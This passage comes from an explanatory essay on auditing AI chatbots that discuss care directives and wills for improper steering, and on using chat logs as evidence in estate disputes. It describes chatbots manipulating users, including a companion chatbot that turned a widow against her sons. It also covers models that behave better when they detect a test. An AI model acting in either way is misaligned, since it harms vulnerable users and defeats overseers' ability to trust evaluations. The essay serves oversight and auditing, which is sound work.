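4. Have doctors write a one-page information sheet about the options. List comfort care first on half the copies and life-prolonging treatment first on the other half.
5. Run every persona many times in two arms. In one arm the simulated patient reads the sheet, and in the other it talks to the product.
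6. Record the final choice on a separate form that is identical in both arms, so that the product cannot influence the answer through the way it asks the question.
7. Change one factor at a time and run the audit again.

The table gives examples for the last step. Its final row concerns a tool that discusses wills.

| Factor | Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | The same patient, rested or exhausted | The tool has most influence on people who are least able to resist |
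| Memory | The tool with and without records of earlier conversations | Its influence grows with use |
| Standing instructions | The tool with and without the hospital's text about costs | The hospital's finances affect the advice |
| Order | Comfort care mentioned first or last | Presentation alone changes choices |
| Who gains | A charity that pays the provider, or one that does not | The provider favours its partner |

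An exhausted persona may agree with anything, including the information sheet. The auditor should therefore measure how much more often exhausted personas agree with the product than with the sheet, and compare that difference with the one for rested personas.

An information sheet is a poor comparison for a companion chatbot, which may influence someone for weeks before wills come up. To test the widow's chatbot, an auditor could simulate sixty evenings of conversation with its memory switched on, then ask the simulated widow how she wants to divide her estate. For comparison, the auditor would repeat the simulation with a version instructed not to take sides about her sons.

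### The value-sensitivity study

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) used part of this method, changing only what patients said about their values. Basu took two cases from the records of people on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for those with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

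Each case had 13 versions. In one, the patient stated no preference. In each of the other twelve, the patient took one of two opposite positions on one of six subjects: quality or length of life, risk, cost, the burden of treatment, natural remedies, and how much the patient wanted to decide alone. For example, one patient wanted to "maximize longevity even if treatment burden and side effects are high". Four language models answered each version once, for 104 trials in total. The models recommended a treatment and scored their own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

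| Model | Score with no stated preference | Average change when the patient stated one | Changes in the direction Basu expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |

The first column of scores, for patients who expressed no preference, may matter most for steering. GPT-5.2's recommendations there were 1.5 points more aggressive than Claude's or Gemini's, so a hospital's choice of supplier could affect treatment before a patient states any preference. These scores also depended on the illness. GPT-5.2 scored 4 for the heart case and 3 for the cancer case, so a test on one disease might not reveal a slant on another.

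The instructions told all four models to take the patient's values into account. The models reported acknowledging those values in every trial where the patient stated any, but their recommendations often changed little. An auditor therefore cannot treat a phrase such as "given what matters to you" as evidence that the advice reflects the patient's values. Basu also tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions, and none made a statistically significant difference. When the model had to list the patient's values before answering, its recommendations responded to them slightly less.

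A model that responds too little to patients' values pulls everyone towards its own default, but responding more is not always better. Basu counted a change as correct if the model gave less aggressive advice to a patient who preferred natural remedies. A man with chest discomfort who distrusts drugs may still urgently need a heart test, so scoring models on responsiveness could reward sycophancy.

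The study, which Basu presents as a pilot, is a useful precedent for changing one factor at a time. Two cases and one run per version are too few to rank the models, all of which have newer successors. No doctor checked the scores the models gave themselves. Each trial was a single answer, with no patient who replied, hesitated or made a choice, so the study cannot show how even a ten-minute conversation, let alone a year with a companion chatbot, would affect someone's decision.

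### How many conversations are enough

In an invented audit, simulated patients choose comfort care in 52% of 400 runs with the information sheet and 61% of 400 runs with the product. The gap is 9 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance if the auditor repeated the audit, is

√(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 400 + 0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 2 to 16 points. The product is probably steering patients, but the auditor cannot tell whether it sways one patient in fifty or one in six.

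Smaller gaps need far more runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap at the usual 5% threshold, the auditor needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,400 runs in each arm.

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that threshold and that chance of detection, and 0.25 is the largest variance a yes-or-no choice can have. Running 8,800 simulated conversations would be fairly easy. A trial with 8,800 seriously ill patients would be about eighteen times the size of the larger trial of pre-marked directives.

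A product should not pass merely because the auditor found no significant gap, since a small audit would often miss one. The auditor should decide in advance what gap is acceptable and require the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. If the limit were, for example, 3 points in either direction, an audit with 400 runs per arm could not pass any product with results like these, because the interval would be almost 14 points wide. With 4,400 runs per arm, the interval would extend about 2.1 points either way, so a product would pass if its measured gap was below about 0.9 points. The legal tests do not specify a limit.

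The overall gap can also be zero when the product steers personas in opposite directions. Suppose half the personas put comfort first and half want to live as long as possible. If the product talks a tenth of the first group into accepting ventilators and a tenth of the second group into refusing them, the totals stay the same. The auditor should therefore also count how often each persona's choice differs from the one the doctors expected.

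The formulas are valid only if every run is independent. An auditor learns less from ten runs of the retired bus driver than from one run each of ten different patients, so an auditor using 40 personas should base the interval on the variation between personas. Checking whether the product steers exhausted patients more than rested ones takes about four times as many runs in total as measuring a single gap with the same precision. An auditor who tests twenty factors that make no difference can expect about one false alarm at the 5% threshold. Basu allowed for this by lowering the threshold to about 0.1%.

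### Outcomes, tactics and referrals

The gap in choices measures the product's effect but does not show how it came about. An auditor should also check whether the product broke any of the conduct limits and whether it suggested seeking advice from a person when it should have.

| Measure | What the auditor counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering of outcomes | Final choices, compared with those made after reading the sheet | Pressure that this set of simulated patients happened to resist |
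| Forbidden tactics | Replies that break a limit, such as advice to keep a will secret | Accurate answers that leave out one option |
| Failure to refer | Conversations about the user's own will or directive that never suggest an independent person | Whether the user took the suggestion seriously |

Counting a system's tactics and measuring its effect on people's decisions may give different results. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested two models on policy questions and found them about equally persuasive, but a count of tactics would have exaggerated the difference between them. In contrast, participants in the ACPAgent study changed their minds about resuscitation after reading an ordinary explanation, in which an auditor might have found nothing to forbid.

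A gap in choices does not prove improper influence. If the bus driver wrongly believes that hospice patients get no pain relief, a good product will correct him, and he may then choose differently. The auditor should therefore read the conversations behind any large gap. The test should also include personas with no mistaken beliefs, since correcting a mistake cannot explain a gap in their choices.

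A forbidden tactic should count against the product even if it had no effect on the simulated person, because a frail person might have given in. Such tactics may be rare and easy for an auditor to miss. If 400 conversations contain no breach, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (three divided by the number of conversations, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). At that rate, a million such conversations a year would include about 7,500 breaches.

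Referrals are the easiest of the three to check, so providers might be tempted to publish only those results. Those results would be of little use in assessing the widow's chatbot, since she did see a solicitor.

### Tools that label manipulative messages

Reading thousands of conversations takes people a long time, so auditors will want software to find the forbidden tactics. Smith and colleagues tried to build such software for their live warnings. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 of their manipulative agent's replies, and a language model then labelled the same replies. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 for the two humans. It was between 0.01 and 0.11 for the language model and the humans, and the researchers abandoned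 the idea.

Errors on this scale would make a manipulative product look much like an honest one. The difference that a labeller reports between two products equals the real difference multiplied by

(share of breaches it catches) − (share of clean replies it wrongly flags).

A fairly good labeller might catch 70% of breaches and wrongly flag 5% of clean replies. If one product breaks a limit in 2% of its replies and another in 10%, this labeller will flag 6.3% and 11.5% of their replies. Both figures are wrong, but the worse product still has the higher one. If a labeller catches only 10% of breaches and wrongly flags 8% of clean replies, the measured gap between the same products shrinks from 8 percentage points to less than 0.2, and a clean result from that labeller is worthless as evidence.

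Narrower questions would probably help people agree when they judge transcripts. People disagree about whether a reply is flattering or kind, but they can check whether the product named a beneficiary before the user did. Most of the proposed limits on suggesting heirs, secrecy and haste can become questions like this. The limit on criticising relatives is harder to turn into such a question, because "you deserve better than this" could be sympathy or an accusation.

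An auditor should also measure the labeller's errors before trusting it. One way is to instruct a model to break particular limits in some replies, mix these with replies that break none, and count the labeller's mistakes. Human readers would have to confirm that the breaches appear in the text, since a model may carry out a tactic badly.

### Simulated patients and real ones

An AI model playing a patient may be easier or harder to influence than a real patient. A sycophantic model may give in too readily. A model also doesn't have the problems real patients can have, such as misplacing their glasses, falling asleep halfway through an answer or saying yes because a nurse is waiting for the tablet. If the auditor gets very different results when two different models play the patients, the findings probably depend more on those models than on the product being tested.

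An auditor could check how realistic simulated patients are by giving them the forms from the trials by Halpern and colleagues, in which pre-marked options shifted real patients' choices. If the marks hardly affect the simulated patients, they are probably harder to steer than real ones, and the audit will understate the problem. If the marks affect them about as much, that is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the model may have read about these trials in its training data, and patients may respond differently to a conversation than to a form.

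Until someone has made such checks, simulation is better for comparing two versions of a product than for predicting its effect on patients. An expert witness could say that one version steered simulated patients more than another, but should not tell a court that the product changed the decisions of 9% of the people who used it.

Better predictions require trials with real people, who may be dying. Researchers can sometimes run such trials responsibly, as Halpern's team did by explaining the slanted forms to patients afterwards. A trial of a manipulative chatbot would be much harder to justify, because a patient could die or lose capacity before the researchers explained the manipulation. Telling patients beforehand that the chatbot may try to steer them would be more honest, but would probably put them on guard and change the result.

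Researchers could avoid most of this problem by randomly assigning patients to either the hospital's existing tool or a version with stricter limits, so that no patient receives anything worse than the usual tool. They could also record patients' choices without filing them as directives, and have a doctor go through the real directive separately. Healthy volunteers in their eighties would be a sensible first group, since existing persuasion experiments included so few old people.

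### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests advanced models, lists this among the reasons why testing only the finished model is insufficient. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the organisation's joint work with OpenAI showed how such awareness affects models' behaviour.

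Simulated patients could easily reveal to an AI system that it is being tested. A real widow does not start a conversation by stating her age, her loneliness, the value of her house and her wish to change her will. A persona should reveal such facts gradually, make spelling mistakes and spend most evenings talking about other things.

Developers can make tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method in which OpenAI replays past conversations, with privacy protections, to a new model before release. OpenAI reported that this made the model less likely to recognise a test. An outside auditor would need the provider's help to do the same. The user's messages are also already written, so they do not change in response to what the new model says.

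An auditor can also search a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, for remarks about being tested. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had access to this text when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model behaves well mainly in the runs where it mentions a test, the audit has probably overestimated how well the model treats ordinary users. The absence of such remarks is less informative, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

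### Products that change every week

An audit covers only the version tested. A provider may replace the model, change its standing instructions or add a memory feature the following week, and users may not notice. Even versions of similar size can differ in how persuasive they are, as the two versions of GPT-4o did in the political experiments.

Repeating the full audit after every change would be impractical, so a provider could run a shorter test each time and commission the full audit once or twice a year, or whenever it changes the model or how memory works. Each test should compare the new version with the original information sheet, not with the previous version. If five updates each add 2 points of steering, comparing each version only with the one before may miss every increase, even though the total reaches 10 points.

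The auditor should also keep some personas secret, because a provider that knew them all could train its product to behave well with those personas without changing how it treats real users.

### Who could audit, and with what access

Anyone with an ordinary account could carry out much of this audit. A university, a consumer group or the hospital itself can run conversations, record choices and count referrals. A hospital is particularly well placed because it can refuse to buy a tool whose provider will not keep the version fixed during the test. But an outsider cannot see the provider's hidden instructions or know whether a charity pays the provider for recommendations. A contract would be better evidence of such a payment than any number of transcripts. Apollo Research similarly argues that many safety risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

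Two large providers have agreed to give evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details its own terms.

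| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say whether it thinks they were justified. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with limits on what they can see | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. |
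| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their chains of thought and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that are only for internal use. |

These agreements concern the safety of advanced models, not wills or care directives. Transluce's work is the most relevant because it will examine, among other things, how well OpenAI's own tests detect manipulation. The ban on publishing results about internal models would hardly affect an auditor of a care-planning tool, since patients use released models. The redactions could be a serious problem, though, because a provider might claim that the hidden instructions that explain why its product steers patients are confidential.

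Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state how far they depended on the redacted evidence. An influence audit could similarly keep the provider's instructions confidential but publish the size of the gap, the number of runs and the effect of removing those instructions.

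These terms are still better than some that evaluators accepted earlier in 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic required no redactions.

Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme but considers it weaker than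 the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Funding is another difficulty. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which protects its independence, but it is hard to imagine funding hundreds of audits of small care-planning tools this way. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. For care-planning tools, hospitals could pay into a common fund that chooses the auditor, so that no provider picks its own.

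Repeatable tests would reduce the need to trust any one evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests important alongside access and expertise. If an auditor publishes the information sheet, the scoring rules and most of the personas, a sceptical researcher with an ordinary account can run the same comparison. The evaluators' expertise would have to include medicine and law. Someone skilled at detecting deception in a language model may not notice that its description of a feeding tube is unfair, but a palliative-care nurse probably would.

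## Conversation records as evidence

An audit can show how a product treats simulated people, but a court in a will dispute has to decide what happened to one real person, who is dead. There is no transcript of what Rita Rea said to her mother at home. In Canada, courts increasingly rely on emails, texts and other digital evidence to fill such gaps, according to Hull & Hull's *Undue Influence in the Digital Age*. A chatbot may leave a conversation log of everything it and the user said, so the widow's sons might be able to read every reply that encouraged her anger at them.

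### What an adequate log contains

The words alone would not tell the sons enough. A useful log has seven parts:

- Every message from both sides, including replies the user rejected and messages the user rewrote. These show who first suggested each gift.
- The date and time of each message, which a court can compare with hospital notes or the day of signing.
- The model version in use, and the date of every change.
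- The standing instructions and who wrote them. Without these, the nephew's lies about the sons would look like the chatbot's own idea.
- The stored memory as it stood at each date. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says that even a temporary chat, which stays out of the user's history, can draw on existing memories if the user leaves personalisation on.
- Each draft of the will or directive, with a link from every clause to the messages that produced it.
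- Account, device and log-in records.

LM Studio, a program for running language models on one's own computer, saves each chat in a file that records the times, prompts, replies, model and settings, according to *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026). But whoever controls the computer could edit the file. A provider can guard against tampering by computing a hash of each day's log and lodging the hash with an outside body. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the log.

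Asking the chatbot again will not fill the gaps. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) explains that a system's output depends heavily on context and earlier input. The output also varies by chance, and the provider may have retired the model. If the provider has kept the old model, instructions and memory, an expert could replay the widow's conversation up to the point where the chatbot suggested rewarding the people who turn up, and generate the next reply a hundred times. That would show whether the suggestion was rare or typical, but not what she would have decided after a different reply.

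### The lawyer's file

A lawyer's file covers much less time than a year of chats, but the lawyer who kept it can serve as a witness. Hull & Hull advise lawyers to ask who arranged the meeting, see the client alone, and note the client's understanding of the will and reasons for each decision. For video calls, they suggest having the client show the whole room on camera.

| Question | Good lawyer's file | Complete chat log |
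|---|---|---|
| Did the testator have capacity? | Notes by someone who met the testator and can testify | Indirect signs, such as confusion about relatives or property |
| Who was in the room? | A note of who attended, and of a private meeting | Usually nothing |
| Why did the testator choose this gift? | The reasons given that day | The reasons, and how they changed over months |
| Who first suggested it? | What the testator told the lawyer | The first message about it, if the early chats survive |
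| Did the testator understand the will? | A record of the explanation and the testator's questions | The text of an explanation that the testator may not have read |

When someone writes a will with AI alone, the main loss is evidence of who was present and who gave the instructions. Cole Schotz's *The Risks of Using Artificial Intelligence to Draft Wills and Testamentary Devices* points out that a language model cannot see who is present or tell whether someone else is supplying the prompts. In New York, courts also presume that a will was validly signed if a lawyer drafted it and supervised the signing. Witnesses to a home-made will can describe the signing, but probably not the weeks of drafting.

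Since the 1979 case *Larke v Nugus*, English courts have expected a solicitor who drafted a seriously disputed will to give a statement about how the client came to make it, but no such practice covers chatbot providers.

The widow has both kinds of record. Her solicitor's notes show that she was composed and had good reasons for the new will, and the log shows where she got those reasons. Fewer people may have both records in future, because more may rely on AI instead of a lawyer. According to ElderLawAnswers' *Is Using Artificial Intelligence to Plan Your Will Safe?*, the share of Americans who say they trust AI more than a human lawyer for estate planning rose from 20% to 30% between 2025 and 2026.

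### Retention and access after a death

Whether the log survives depends on the product and on who holds the phone. Many AI applications do not store conversations by default. ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI then schedules a deleted chat for permanent erasure within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats it has already separated from the account. Its support staff cannot restore a deleted chat. A nephew who has his aunt's passcode could delete her chats on the evening she dies. Unless her sons get a court or the provider to preserve the chats within about a month, the chats may be erased before the sons have seen the will.

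Courts can order AI companies to keep chats that users have deleted. One court ordered OpenAI to do so in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others. OpenAI says this duty ended on 26 September 2025.

An executor who has the dead person's phone may be able to read the chats. Without the phone, an executor's right to them is unsettled in the United States. Most states have adopted a uniform act on digital assets, which lets an executor get the content of a dead person's electronic communications only if that person consented or a court orders it. The company must usually hand over other digital assets unless the person prohibited it. The act's definition of communications draws on the federal Stored Communications Act, so an executor's rights may depend on whether that federal law covers chatbots.

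OpenAI wanted a dead attacker's chats kept under seal in lawsuits against the company over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered most of the chats made public and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge did not rule that the act does not apply, and the parties already had the chats. But the finding weakens one ground a provider might use to refuse the widow's sons.

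The sons may need a court order of their own, because the executor of the new will has little reason to help them attack it. In England and Wales, a court can order someone outside the case to disclose documents that are likely to support one side, if this is necessary for fairness or to save costs. Relatives cannot use the data-protection right to request personal records, since that right belongs only to living people. A foreign provider may also resist, even when the order comes from a body with far more resources than the sons. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review an order from the privacy commissioner.

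Cost should be less of an obstacle, because the chats in a will dispute belong to one person and concern the question in dispute. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) describes copyright litigation in which the court made OpenAI produce millions of anonymised chats but did not make the New York Times hand over its own AI logs, which were not relevant to the central issue and would have taken over 1,300 hours to review.

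### Whether the chats are privileged

Privilege is the right to withhold certain communications, chiefly those between lawyer and client, from the other side in a case. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's chats with Anthropic's Claude about his defence. The reasons were that Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data, and the defendant's lawyers had not directed him to seek legal advice from Claude. Rakoff also refused to protect the chats as "work product", meaning material prepared for litigation, because the defendant had acted on his own.

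Civil courts have given users more protection. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, count four decisions, from Michigan, Colorado, Texas and New York, that protected people's use of AI to prepare their cases. In the New York case, a man without a lawyer had used ChatGPT in a business dispute, and his opponents subpoenaed OpenAI for his prompts and ChatGPT's replies. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, quashed the subpoena, following the Colorado court's view that people can reasonably expect some privacy even though they know a company stores what they type.

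Neither line of cases is likely to protect the widow's chats, because she was talking about her sons rather than preparing for a lawsuit. If she had also asked how to defend the will against them, her executor could argue that this part was work product. But New York protects only material prepared solely for litigation, and the other side can still obtain it if they have a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. The sons would have a strong argument for both need and hardship, since their mother cannot testify.

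A client who pastes her solicitor's letter into an AI chat could lose the privilege that protects it. In a 2026 English case about a lawyer's conduct, the Upper Tribunal said that putting client documents into ChatGPT places them in the public domain and waives privilege, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. Osborne Clarke describes this as the first direct comment on the question by an English court or tribunal. The ruling may not last, and Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that lawyers should read it in the light of what happens to an uploaded document. The point often matters less in American will disputes, because courts usually set lawyer-client privilege aside when both sides claim through the same dead client.

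### Who was typing

A log shows which account sent a message, but not who typed it. Hull & Hull treat it as a warning sign if a relative or carer controls the client's device, or if someone who has always avoided technology suddenly starts making a will online with a relative's help. Message times and, on some platforms, locations can support the suspicion. For example, if a client's instructions to cut out her sons were all sent on Tuesday afternoons, when her nephew visited, a court would want to hear evidence from the nephew.

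Writing style is weaker evidence, because a sudden improvement in spelling might mean either that the nephew started writing the messages or that the widow started using dictation. A recording of her voice would be more reliable and might reveal a second person in the room, but it would be much more intrusive.

One account may also not contain every relevant conversation. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, and the attacker opened another. The sons would have to ask about other accounts and chatbots, including any their mother used before this one.

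### A settled wish or one the system built

The log might survive only for the widow's last month, when she says on most evenings, firmly and in her own words, that the house should go to the neighbours who turned up. Her beneficiaries would call this a settled wish, and a judge might well agree. But the missing records from the first month could have shown her saying that her sons were probably busy and the chatbot telling her she deserved better.

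It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, because hundreds of replies praising a gift can look like a campaign to persuade the user, even if she had decided on the gift years before she first opened the app.

Some invented figures show why the early messages are worth more. Suppose the chatbot is the first to suggest a gift in 20% of cases where the wish is really the user's own, and in 70% of cases where the system built it. A court that starts with no view either way, and learns that the chatbot suggested the gift, should put the chance that the wish was the user's own at

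0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 22%.

If users express the wish firmly in their last week in 90% of both kinds of case, that week's records don't help the court tell the two apart. The 22% doesn't decide the case either, because under *Hall v Hall* a wish can be valid even if it came from someone else's persuasion. The court would also want evidence from before the first chat, such as old wills, letters and friends' memories.

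Each side will prefer to submit extracts. KnowTechie reports that in a lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, OpenAI selected chats and filed them under seal. A neutral expert could read the whole log first and give both sides every passage about the family, the will and the user's health. If the log covers a year of nightly conversation, the expert may want to search it with an AI, and would then need to keep a record of that search. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes an American ruling that the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents were part of the basis for her opinions. Her team had not kept a complete record of the prompts.

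### When the provider has no record

Courts have long held missing evidence against the person who should have produced it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the best quality unless the goldsmith produced them. Modern rules on lost data can be narrower. American federal courts let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if a party to the case intended to deprive the other side of them. A provider that routinely erased the widow's chats before anyone threatened to sue would be unlikely to face that presumption.

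*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), written for the European Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, goes further. It would require producers to build in logging where the information is typically essential and the burden, including any loss of privacy, is proportionate. If the log is missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court would presume the fact that the log should have proved, unless the other side disproves it. The Commission later proposed a milder rule, summarised in cep's *AI Liability*, under which the court would presume that a defendant that disobeyed an order to disclose evidence had breached its duty of care. The Commission has since withdrawn that proposal, and neither rule is law in England and Wales, the United States or Canada.

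In the widow's case, the Expert Group's rule would let a court presume that the chatbot first suggested cutting out her sons. The court could not presume that she would otherwise have kept the old will, since no log could prove that. Because the neighbours never controlled the record, the presumption should apply only against the provider, either in a claim for compensation or in a dispute over a gift to the provider. The provider could rebut the presumption with evidence such as tests showing that the version she used almost never brought up heirs.

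The strongest objection comes from the Expert Group itself. It concludes that a talking doll that might manipulate a child by repeating brand names should not keep logs, because recording the child's conversations would do more harm than the logs could prevent. People tell companion chatbots things that are at least as private. Someone who knows that her sons may one day read her complaints might stop confiding in the chatbot. She might instead follow ElderLawAnswers' advice to turn off memory and replace names with labels such as "Child A", which would protect her privacy but make her wishes harder to prove.

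The comparison with the doll is weaker where the provider already keeps the conversations. OpenAI retains tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). For such a company, the added intrusion is that some chats are kept longer and more people see them. OpenAI still resisted handing over users' chats in the copyright case and compared them to private emails, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports.

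Sealed storage could reduce the harm. The provider would encrypt the old chats and split the key with an independent body, such as a probate registry, so that neither could open them alone. After the user's death, a judge could order the chats opened for the neutral expert. The system still has to process each message to reply, so sealing protects only the stored copy.

When someone first asks for help with a will, the chatbot could also let them choose whether to seal the relevant conversations or leave the usual deletion rules in place. The offer has to cover earlier conversations about the family, because the weeks that matter most in the widow's case came before the first mention of a will. A provider that made the offer and followed the user's choice should not face the presumption, even if the user chose deletion.

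The nephew could exploit this by choosing deletion on his aunt's tablet. The provider should therefore record when someone deleted the chats and from which device, without keeping their content. If that device was his, the court could treat him as it treated the goldsmith.

A request to a provider for the conversation can take weeks, which is too slow when a care directive is disputed. A hospital that supplies a care-planning tool could, with the patient's agreement, attach the relevant conversation to the directive in the medical record. The doctor could then read it with the patient while the patient can still make corrections.
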